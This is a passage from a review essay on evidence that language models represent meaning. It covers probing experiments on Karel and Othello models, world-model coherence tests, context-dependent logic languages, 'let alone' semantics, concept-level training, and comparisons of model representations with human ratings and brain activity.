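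A powerful probe might get such answers even from a model that did not represent the robot's position. If the activations contained only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, the probe could learn from its own training what each command does. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and trained new probes on the same activations. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every command did something different; for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. The new probes should have done as well as the old ones if the activations held only the grid and the commands, but worse if they held the robot's real position, because the probes would then have had to work backwards from it.

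| Score for the robot's current state (%) | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Probe with one extra layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Probe with two extra layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse, which supports the view that the activations contain more than a list of commands. But the differences are modest, and the largest are hard to interpret. In normal Karel, two of the five commands turn the robot. When all the commands change, four of the five turn it, which may make its direction harder to track regardless of what the activations contain. Swapping left and right is a fairer test because it mostly mirrors the robot's path, and under that change the scores dropped by only 1.4 to 5.9 points across all the probes and time steps.

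This procedure changes what the probe must learn but not the model's activations, so it can't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command, although Jin and Rinard call it an intervention. They also found that probes could predict the robot's state two commands ahead, before the model had written those commands. However, the best probe scored 77.3 percent, barely more than the 75.6 percent one would get by knowing the current state and assuming it stays the same.

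### A board the model never saw

Experiments with the game Othello come closer to showing that a model uses its representations. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares such as "C5" and "D6". The model had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and was given no information about which squares were neighbours.

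The move to which the model assigned the highest probability was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. The model couldn't have done this by memorizing games. The researchers trained a new model after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

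At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7 percent of the squares, compared with about 26 percent for a probe of an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one chosen square, and ran the rest of the model. Its predicted moves contained an average of 0.12 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the adjustment had had no effect. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model wasn't just recalling a similar game. This evidence meets both conditions for representation, because the activations carried information about the board and the model used it.

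Linear probes did badly in the same study, misreading at least 20 percent of the squares, because Li and colleagues had used them to classify each disc as black or white, as a human player would. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" can read the board almost perfectly, even in a model with a single layer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes work by Nanda and colleagues, who changed the model's moves with a simple linear edit to the same representation. People easily understand "mine" and "theirs", but probing for the more obvious categories of black and white still made a simple representation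 look complicated. The same could happen with categories that are much further from ours.

The result also appears across several architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features. This is some evidence for the mildest version of the hypothesis, which covers only networks that training produces, although seven models are a small sample.

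### Many small rules

A person learns one rule for trapping discs and applies it everywhere on the board, but the network may rely on many narrower rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarize two studies of how it does this. In "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", Lin and colleagues found a neuron that becomes active after a trapping move and flips the opponent's discs in the model's representation. Singh and colleagues described each neuron by the board patterns that activate it, and found many in the model's later layers that implement a piece of the trapping rule.

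One such rule might be that a move to C3 is legal if C3 is empty, C4 holds an opponent's disc and C5 holds one of the player's own. Each rule specifies an empty square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. There are only 960 such rules on an 8-by-8 board, leaving out the four central squares, which are never empty. A network with 25 million parameters has plenty of room to store each rule separately, so the argument from limited size has little force in Othello.

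But these templates refer to the state of the board. Whether "C4 is theirs" is true depends on the whole history of the game, since a disc can change colour many times. A model that uses such rules still has to represent the position, even if it has no general concept of trapping. It would make the right inferences without the single concept from which a person derives them.

Cao and colleagues also measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, which rose during the game but stayed at about 7 percent or less. Giving 7 percent to illegal moves adds about 0.1 bits of avoidable loss on that move. This total is more informative than the tiny error rate for the model's first choice, because the loss depends on all the probabilities. A linear probe on the activations could also detect whether a move in the game had been illegal and which rule it had broken, though the researchers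 didn't test whether the model uses this information.

### Whether the implied world is coherent

A model can predict legal moves very reliably without representing the board at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever is on the board. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, then in more than 99 percent of possible positions no column is full, and every move the model predicts is legal.

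If the players in this example choose at random among the open columns, the model's loss is only about 0.03 bits per move above the best possible. A model therefore does not need to represent the board to predict this game to within 0.05 bits per move of the best possible loss.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether models treat whole histories consistently. In their compression test, two histories lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In their distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and the model should identify continuations that are possible after only one of them.

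They applied these tests to models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, and another from random walks through the streets. Both almost always predicted a turn that existed, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91 percent of the time. The researchers also tested the original Othello models, including one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. They then introduced detours by replacing 1 percent of a model's choices with other valid ones, and counted how many routes or games remained valid to the end.

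| Training text | Same state treated alike (%) | Distinguishing continuations recognised (%) | Valid with 1% random detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10 | 20 | 69 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 50 | 100 | 99 |
| Championship Othello | 0 | 27 | 66 |
| Random Othello | 98 | 100 | 99 |

The model trained on random Othello games passed all three tests. The one trained on random walks failed half of the compression tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from its routes, they found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a second map from those. The second map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes weren't just random errors.

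The compression test is harsh on the championship model. A model fails if a single sampled continuation contains a move that has a probability above 1 percent after one history and below 1 percent after the other. Experts rarely play bad moves, so a good model of expert play should give many legal moves a probability near or below that threshold. The detours are better evidence because the model only had to keep producing legal moves. With 10 percent detours, only 5 percent of its games were valid.

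This pattern makes sense because the loss depends only on the situations in the training data. The shortest taxi routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them would not lower its loss by learning how to continue after one. Random walks and random games include many more situations, and a model must handle all of them to predict well. Human text is more like championship games, since people choose what to write and leave most possible sentences unwritten. A language model could therefore have a very low loss on ordinary text and still represent the world behind it incoherently.

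The researchers also tested larger language models on puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating but passed the compression test only 21 percent of the time, and the best model passed 53 percent of the time. These models are now several generations old.

### How a board differs from what people say

A robot's position or a game board differs from the meaning of ordinary speech. A list of Othello moves records every change in the game's world, while a novel omits nearly everything that happens in its world, and readers have to fill it in. Playing C5 has the same effect on a given board no matter who does it or why, but someone who says "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke" could be warning, apologizing or lying. Unlike words, Othello tokens also have no synonyms, metaphorical senses or uses outside the game.

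The Othello model has learned something like the inferential role of a move, meaning what the move makes possible and what it rules out. Nothing in its training connects the moves to wooden discs or a screen. The moves don't determine the board's orientation either, since a game remains legal if one turns the board around and renames the squares to match. The experiments therefore can't settle whether a text model's words refer to anything. A randomly generated game also has no speaker's intention for the model to recover.

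Knowing the hidden state also usually lowers the loss more in Othello than in prose. Suppose that 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A model that knows only which squares are empty has a loss of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, while a model that knows the position has a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Knowing the position therefore saves 1.6 bits on a single token, and similar savings are available throughout the game. In prose, knowing that a trophy is too large for a suitcase might save 0.0009 bits per token on average. Othello shows that training can find a hidden state when it matters for almost every prediction, but most of what people understand matters for far fewer predictions.

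### Expressions that change their meaning

Researchers can make an artificial language more like ordinary language by making meaning depend on context. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues had proved that such dependence can make meaning impossible to learn, but their learner was an idealised program. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested real networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*.

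The training language consisted of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". Each line of text joined two formulas with the same truth value by an equals sign, as in (T and F) = (F or F). The text contained no labels marking formulas as true or false. In a second version of the language, the formulas looked the same, but "(not T)" also turned every T in the neighbouring phrase into F. For example, "((not T) or (T and T))" is true in the first version but false in the second, because the last two Ts count as F.

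The researchers trained two kinds of network with about 87 million parameters each. One predicted text from left to right, as current language models do, and the other filled in hidden symbols using the text on both sides. They then used a probe to classify whether two new formulas had the same truth value. In a separate test without a probe, they checked whether the network gave the right truth value a higher probability than the wrong one. Chance accuracy was 50 percent in every case.

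| Accuracy (%) | Left to right, fixed meanings | Left to right, changing meanings | Fill-in, fixed meanings | Fill-in, changing meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that weighs all positions | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Network's own probabilities | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Context-dependence made meaning harder to learn, but the left-to-right network still learned a good deal. Its five probes averaged 82.5 percent, but one failed, so the other four must have averaged about 91 percent. Probes can miss what a network has learned. For the language with fixed meanings, the simple probe found nothing in the fill-in network, even though the network's own probabilities were right 95 percent of the time.

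The training text mattered as much as the language. The left-to-right network reached 98.8 percent only when, for each line a = b, the text also contained a = a, b = b and b = a. Without the lines in which a formula equals itself, the probe's accuracy was at chance. This may be because tracking truth barely lowers the loss. If the two formulas in a line have nothing in common except their truth value, knowing the value of the first saves at most 1 bit in predicting the second. The formulas averaged about 49 symbols, so a network that ignored truth would have a loss only about 0.01 bits per symbol above the best possible. Apparently, training didn't find so small a gain without the added lines. Comparing the two sides lowers the loss much more on lines that repeat a formula, so those lines may have led the network to compare truth values too.

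Wu and colleagues also looked for a similar context-dependence in English. "He met Yuri Gagarin" and "He met the first person in space" are true in the same circumstances, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true when "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, because she may not know that he went to space. Each sentence in their test had one verb of each kind, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting a word like "wants". The probe was right about 50 percent of the time with activations from GPT-2 and 51 percent with those from BERT, both models from before 2020. Because the simple probe had failed on the fill-in network, this is only weak evidence that GPT-2 and BERT lacked the distinction, and we can conclude little from it about current models.

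### Learning to use "let alone" before learning what it means

Researchers can keep some of the control that artificial text gives them by choosing a few English expressions with precise meanings. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) chose "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Linguists call these paired-focus constructions because they compare two things on a scale. For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that lifting a huge rock is harder.

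To test this, the researchers gave a model the sentence and compared the probabilities of two follow-ups, "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and the same sentence with "harder". A model might prefer "easier" simply because it knows about rocks, so the researchers repeated the test with "or" in place of "let alone". The model passed if "let alone" strengthened its preference:

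loss("harder" | let alone) − loss("easier" | let alone) > loss("harder" | or) − loss("easier" | or)

For instance, suppose that "let alone" makes the wrong follow-up 6 bits more surprising than the right one, while "or" makes it only 4 bits more so. The model passes because "let alone" added 2 bits to the difference. Separate tests covered form. For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is ungrammatical because it lacks a negative.

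The researchers tested 36 models. Even very small ones did well on form, but nearly all models below about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning. A few models near that size scored above 90 percent on both. All the models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up failed the tests of meaning. The shortage of text may not explain these failures, because when the researchers analysed model size and amount of training text together, only size had a significant effect.

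They also tracked Pythia-12b, a model with 12 billion parameters, during training. Its scores on form peaked early, while its scores on meaning rose much later. Improvements in one didn't coincide with improvements in the other. The model eventually understood even odd sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift. Knowledge of rocks alone would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Smaller models depended more on whether the implication was plausible.

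For much of its training, Pythia-12b could predict how people use these expressions without grasping what they imply, as a model that relies on surface statistics would. It is harder to explain that way why the model later learned what they imply, and the learning is also surprising given how little it affects the loss. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 3,000 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text. If understanding the phrase saved 3 bits each time, the average loss would fall by less than 0.00001 bits per token.

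The model probably didn't learn the meaning of "let alone" only from examples of the expression. Its progress on that meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with its progress on questions about physical relations between objects, so knowledge of sizes and weights, which also helps predict much other text, may have made "let alone" easy to learn. This gives some support to the mildest version of the hypothesis, since training can evidently produce understanding that barely improves prediction. But that understanding would not count as necessary at any realistic margin.

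### Training for concepts instead of words

If good prediction requires a human-like similarity structure, making a model's similarities more human should not make its predictions worse. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) tested something close to this in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. They trained nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters a little further, on about 2 million tokens. As in the Conceptizer study, they rewarded the models for predicting any wording of the right concept.

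For each noun, verb or adjective, the researchers collected up to ten synonyms that would fit the sentence, choosing from the model's own 100 most likely continuations. The concept loss depends on the total probability of the original word and its synonyms. Suppose the text reads "this sticker can be placed here", and the model gives 0.2 to "placed", 0.2 to "attached" and 0.1 to "put". The ordinary loss at "placed" is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits. The concept loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, and shifting probability from "placed" to "attached" doesn't change it.

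The researchers then measured how closely the models' similarity scores matched human ratings on nine standard collections of sentence pairs. Concept training improved the match more than the same amount of ordinary training, and increasing the weight of the concept loss improved it further. Replacing the synonyms with random sets of words didn't have the same effect.

Overall, the concept-trained models predicted text about as well as the original models, but slightly worse than models given the same amount of ordinary training. Their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, was 1 to 2 points higher than that of the models given ordinary training. A rise from 15 to 16.5, for example, would add about 0.14 bits per token to the loss.

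Concept training did improve prediction of the nouns, verbs and adjectives themselves, but not because the models agreed more closely with people. The researchers also tried ordinary training with five times as much weight on those words. The resulting models predicted them better than concept-trained models of about the same overall perplexity, but matched human ratings less well.

This counts against the claim that a model's similarities must approach ours as its loss falls. It is less clear that the better predictors represented meaning in a less human way, because the researchers measured similarity by averaging the activations of the final layer, which exists to produce the next token. Earlier layers may have had more human-like similarities. Larger models, which generally predict better, also scored slightly lower on this measure than smaller ones, and the researchers suggest the same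 explanation. Applying the concept loss to a single word in each passage worked about as well as applying it to all of them. Training on so few words is unlikely to have taught the models many new similarities, and may have mostly moved existing ones to the final layer.

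## Comparisons with human judgements and brain activity

In the concept-training experiment, researchers trained models to agree more closely with human similarity ratings. Most comparisons between models and people use models not trained for this agreement, to see how much of it arises anyway. If predicting text well requires a human-like similarity structure, models that predict well should match people closely, and the match should improve as prediction improves.

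### Comparing two tables of similarities

A person's idea of a glass and a model's list of several thousand numbers have no common units, so researchers can't compare them directly. In representational similarity analysis, they compare the relations between items instead. They make one table of how similar each pair of words is for people and another for the model, then calculate the correlation between the two. The model's similarities are usually cosines, which are 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

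Three words give three pairs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair | People (0 to 10) | Other people (0 to 10) | Language model | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass, cup | 9 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| glass, kettle | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| cup, kettle | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Correlation with the first group | | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The model's correlation of 0.76 is hard to interpret without the columns on either side. The second group of people provides a ceiling. If they had also reached only 0.76, the model would agree with people as well as people agree with each other. The last column is a baseline that uses vectors recording only how often each word occurs near other words. These vectors rate "cup" and "kettle" as similar because both occur in sentences about tea. They reach 0.50, so only the model's improvement over that could be evidence that it has more than co-occurrence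 statistics.

Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 5,000 words give about 12.5 million pairs. Even a perfect correlation across all of them would be evidence only about similarity structure.

### Concepts worked out from descriptions

Some of the most favourable results come from base models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead of single words, since a word like "bat" is ambiguous. They showed a model some examples of descriptions paired with their words, then had it predict the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They then studied the activations from which the model made its prediction. The largest Llama 3 model they used, with 70 billion parameters, gave exactly the right word 79.5 percent of the time with one example and 89.5 percent of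 the time with 24.

To check whether the model was only copying, the researchers included the test description among the examples and gave it a wrong label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right word more often.

They compared the model's representations with people's similarity ratings for a standard set of 999 word pairs, with people's choices of the odd one out from pictures of three objects, and with categories that people had assigned to the objects. The baselines were FastText, whose vectors come from the contexts words occur in, and a set of vectors that separates the different senses of a word.

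| | Llama 3 70B | Sense vectors | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out predicted correctly (%) | 52.4 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| Category predicted correctly (%) | 90.6 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

For the odd-one-out task, the researchers estimated from people's disagreements that no model could score above 67.7 percent. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent. Llama covered 56 percent of the distance from chance to the maximum, the sense vectors 48 percent and FastText 30 percent. Llama's lead over the sense vectors is small compared with its remaining distance from the maximum. Llama did worst where people had chosen mainly by colour or texture, which is unsurprising because people had seen pictures and Llama had only text.

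The model's representations also contained finer distinctions. The researchers used them to predict how people would rate items for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and their speed. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations exceeded 0.5. The correlation was weakest for clothes rated by age.

These results come from activations, so the model can't have produced them just by repeating an answer it had read. However, the model has to identify a concept in this task, which it seldom has to do so directly when predicting ordinary text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it generates text in the usual way.

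### Good, strong and active

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as "soft" to "hard" and "kind" to "cruel". They found that three underlying dimensions captured most of what dozens of scales recorded: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers found the same three dimensions in many countries.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same dimensions in three Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. They had survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales from 1,750 people in the United States. To find a scale in a model, they averaged the differences between the embeddings of ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel". This gave a direction from one end of the scale to the other, and a word's score was the cosine between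 its embedding and that direction.

The scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale, so they accounted for between 9 and 49 percent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers then looked for the combinations of scales that captured the most variation in the scores. Three combinations, which resembled evaluation, potency and activity, captured between 40 and 55 percent of it. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, three of them would have captured about 11 percent.

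The dimensions also affected the models' answers. For example, the researchers could move the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" and measure whether the model became more likely to call winter "kind". Such side effects were larger for scales whose directions were closer to the one they had changed.

The similarity to human ratings is only weak evidence for human semantics over surface statistics. An embedding comes before any of the model's processing, so it is closer to a traditional word vector than to an interpretation of a sentence. Kozlowski and colleagues say that researchers already recognise a similar structure in word2vec, a much simpler system that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. People tend to write about kind things in the same contexts as other good things, so a system that learns from those contexts should pick up the connection.

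### Robins, penguins and the cost of a category

People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' representations reflect both human categories and these differences in typicality. They digitised data from three classic psychological studies, together covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared it with the representations of more than 40 models.

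To compare categories, the researchers used a program to sort each model's representations into as many groups as people had used. They scored the agreement between the two groupings from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a model with only 340 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words, reached 0.60. The simple vectors of word2vec and a similar system, GloVe, did about as well as modern language models, so this agreement is not evidence that a model represents more than which words occur together.

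The models did poorly on typicality. The researchers measured how close each item was to its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. For most models that predict the next token, the correlation was below 0.15 at the input embeddings. It was between 0.25 and 0.40 for simple word vectors and several models with other training objectives. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

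This may partly reflect a poor method of extracting the information. The distance between "robin" and "bird" could depend on how often writers use the words in similar positions, while the facts that make a robin typical might lie along other directions. The descriptions that Xu, Zhang and colleagues used showed fine differences in speed and size that a single distance between two words would miss.

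Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the expense of meaning. They score a way of grouping items by

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group gives about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β is the weight given to distortion in L. A lower L means a better trade-off between complexity and distortion. For example, suppose four words are at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line, and β is 1. Grouping 0 with 1 and 9 with 10 gives a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.25, so L is 1.25. Grouping 0 with 9 and 1 with 10 gives the same complexity but a distortion of 20.25, so L is 21.25.

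In every comparison, the models' groups scored better than the human categories. But the sorting program, k-means, makes distortion as small as it can, and the researchers measured distortion in the model's own space. Human categories weren't designed to be compact in that space, so they were almost bound to score worse. If two models with different representations were compared this way, each would probably score better than the other in its own space. The result shows that the human categories are not the most compact groups in the models' representations, but it doesn't show that people sacrifice efficiency to preserve meaning.

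Their measurements during training are more useful. They examined 57 stages in the training of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then rose gradually and only a little more. The model evidently learns broad categories early, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis.

### Ratings that models give when asked

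Researchers can also ask a model to rate words, as they would a person. This works even if the developer doesn't release the model's activations, but ratings are a different kind of evidence from activations. A model may rate "lemon" as sour because people have often written that lemons are sour, or because its training text included a published table of ratings. It might also represent something that it fails to express as a number from 1 to 7. Most of the models in these studies have also had chat training, so their ratings are weaker evidence about what prediction alone teaches.

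*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Models agreed with people most on features such as emotion, less on the senses, and least on movement, where raters judged how much they experience a concept through each part of the body. Models also trained on images agreed more closely with people on visual features.

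A preprint of the same project, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives figures for two of the models.

| Correlation with human ratings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median for emotion, salience and mental imagery | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median for the senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
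| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models' ratings of whether a word is good or bad had a correlation above 0.90 with human ratings. To find out how much of the remaining gap was ordinary disagreement between people, the researchers compared individual people with each other and with single runs of the models. GPT-4 agreed with individual people as closely as they agreed with each other about touch, sight, taste, sensations inside the body, and actions of the hands and arms. It agreed less closely about hearing, smell and the other four kinds of movement.

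GPT-4 had learned from images and GPT-3.5 had not. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was larger on dimensions more closely related to sight, with a correlation of 0.77 across 18 dimensions. This suggests that images helped, but OpenAI published little about how else the two models differed. The jump from 0.26 to 0.91 for ease of imagining is so large that part of it may be due to GPT-3.5 having trouble with the task. A result described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* gives another reason for doubt. Wu, Conde and colleagues substantially improved a model's performance on this kind of judgement by training it further on some of the human sensorimotor ratings. This may have taught the model new associations or how people use the scale.

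Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard models as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. The best comparison for this purpose is between two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, and *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains why. If the two models' representations don't differ measurably, there is little basis for claiming that the images mattered. If the representations do differ, the two can't be equally good models of the mind, and further data from people should show which is better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a poor pair for this test because they differ in so many ways.

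How closely models match people also depends on the kind of question. Earlier studies had found that models can approximate people's ratings of emotional and sensory qualities. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, this time with 21 models, and found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how far they grounded the concepts in experience. The researchers also found features inside Gemma models related to the senses, internal states and social life, so the models apparently represent some of this information even though they don't include it in their answers as people do.

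If these gaps are real, they count against the broadest version of the hypothesis. GPT-4 predicts text very well, so anything it lacks about the meaning of "kick" can't be essential to predicting text at that level. But the gaps hardly affect a version about inferential role, because a model could infer that someone who kicks a ball hard is likely to send it far without rating the foot's involvement as people do.

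### Sarcasm, idioms and slang

The meaning of a figurative sentence often differs from what its words suggest, so a model that relied on wording should do especially badly on such sentences. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 240 sentences. Half were ordinary, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or in current slang. The other half were altered versions without the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". The researchers asked 211 students and several models to rate the sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic.

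The study compared the models' ratings with people's in two ways. First, it averaged the ratings for each kind of sentence and correlated the models' averages with people's. Second, it treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space, measured the distances between sentences, and correlated the models' distances with people's. GPT-4's correlation with people was about 0.75 on the first measure and 0.64 on the second. Agreement was generally better for ordinary and emotional sentences than for idioms, humour and slang. Larger Gemma models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

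Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations. Their data don't show this, because both measures use ratings the models gave when asked, not their activations. The second score could also be lower just because it depends on individual sentences, while the first averages out much of the noise. One of the smaller models, Llama 3.2, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.31 on the first measure and 0.49 on the second. When the researchers reworded the prompt slightly, the second score fell to 0.19. A stable internal representation of slang and sarcasm shouldn't depend so much on the instructions.

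The ceiling, which is the agreement between two groups of students, is also uncertain. For the second measure, the study reports it as 0.95 to 1.00 in one experiment and 0.75 to 0.85 in another, although the experiments differed only in the instructions given to the models. GPT-4's score would be about two thirds of the first ceiling but 80 percent of the second.

### Brain activity

Brain activity might seem to show what people represent more directly than ratings do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used brain scans of three people looking at pictures of objects. They fitted a linear map from Llama's representation of each object to the activity at each point in the brain, then tested how well the map predicted the measured activity.

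The predictions succeeded over wide areas of the brain, especially in regions that respond to particular categories such as faces, places and bodies. Llama clearly beat the FastText baseline, which explained almost nothing that Llama didn't. A representation built from people's own similarity judgements explained much of the same activity as Llama but did better in the regions that handle the early stages of vision. This fits Llama's difficulties with colour and texture.

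A fitted map is a more lenient test than representational similarity analysis, since it can give more weight to the activations that help and little or none to the rest. As with a probe, success shows that the model's activations contain information related to the brain's responses, but the model and the brain could organise that information quite differently.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the magnetic activity of one person's brain as that person told eight stories in Mandarin, then that of 22 people as they listened to recordings of the stories. Separately, 20 people and five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten dimensions, including space, emotion, animacy and cause.

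The researchers first analysed the ratings alone, comparing dimensions instead of words. For example, they measured how far words rated high for emotion were also rated high for socialness. The dimension that differed most from the others was space in people's ratings and animacy in the models' ratings. The larger models were generally closer to people, although the researchers had to rely on outside estimates of model size.

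They then used the ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to each dimension as the words came up, and used those estimates to predict activity in the listeners' brains. All five models' ratings predicted this activity better than random numbers did, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much of it the models' ratings and people's ratings explained.

The human and model ratings predicted brain activity equally well overall, but the patterns of predicted activity differed. A classifier using both the location and timing of that activity could distinguish the human ratings from those of every model. The differences were greatest for animacy, emotion and socialness, and larger models were no closer to people on emotion. Hong and colleagues conclude that predicting brain activity equally well is not enough to show that a model represents meaning as people do.

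That conclusion seems right, and it applies to other brain studies too. The favourable half of the result is harder to interpret. The brain data are about the stories' words, and only ratings came from the models, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the models' activations. The researchers controlled for the sounds of the speech but not for how common or predictable each word was, and they did not compare the ratings with a baseline of simple word vectors. The ratings could have beaten random numbers partly because they correlated with something as basic as word frequency.

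### A model's answers and its own activations

Psychologists have to infer how people organise concepts mostly from behaviour, but with a model they can check the inference. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight chat-trained models, using 5,000 common nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

In one task, a model was given a noun and 16 others, and chose the two most closely related to the first. Across 313 trials, each noun was compared with every other. In the second task, the model gave its first five word associations for a noun, and this was repeated 126 times. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar answers, then compared these similarities with those between the model's activations for the same nouns.

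| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's free associations predicted its activations no better than FastText did, even though FastText is unrelated to the model. Forced choices predicted them considerably better, probably because they compared every pair of nouns directly. But the activations of other models predicted the model's activations better than any of its own answers did.

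The activations produced the answers, so the two are related despite the low correlations. An answer depends on many layers and on the wording of the question, and a cosine between two nouns at one layer captures little of that. Still, the results show that inferring a model's internal similarities from its answers is risky. A model could give human-like answers with a quite different internal arrangement, and Bollepally and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Giallanza and Campbell that found such a case. The reverse is also possible, as the Gemma features in *The Grounding Gap* suggest. Researchers therefore need to compare activations to learn how a model arranges words, because agreement in ratings is evidence about what it can say about them.

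### Whether models converge

The high correlation between different models' activations fits the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI models with different data, architectures and training objectives will converge on one shared representation of reality. If this is true, we might expect models to resemble people to some extent too, because both represent the same world.

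Xu, Zhang and colleagues found evidence of convergence among 67 language models. Models that correctly named more than 70 percent of the described concepts had similarity tables that resembled one another, while the tables of models that scored below 50 percent differed from one another. Models whose tables were closer to that of the largest Llama also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83.

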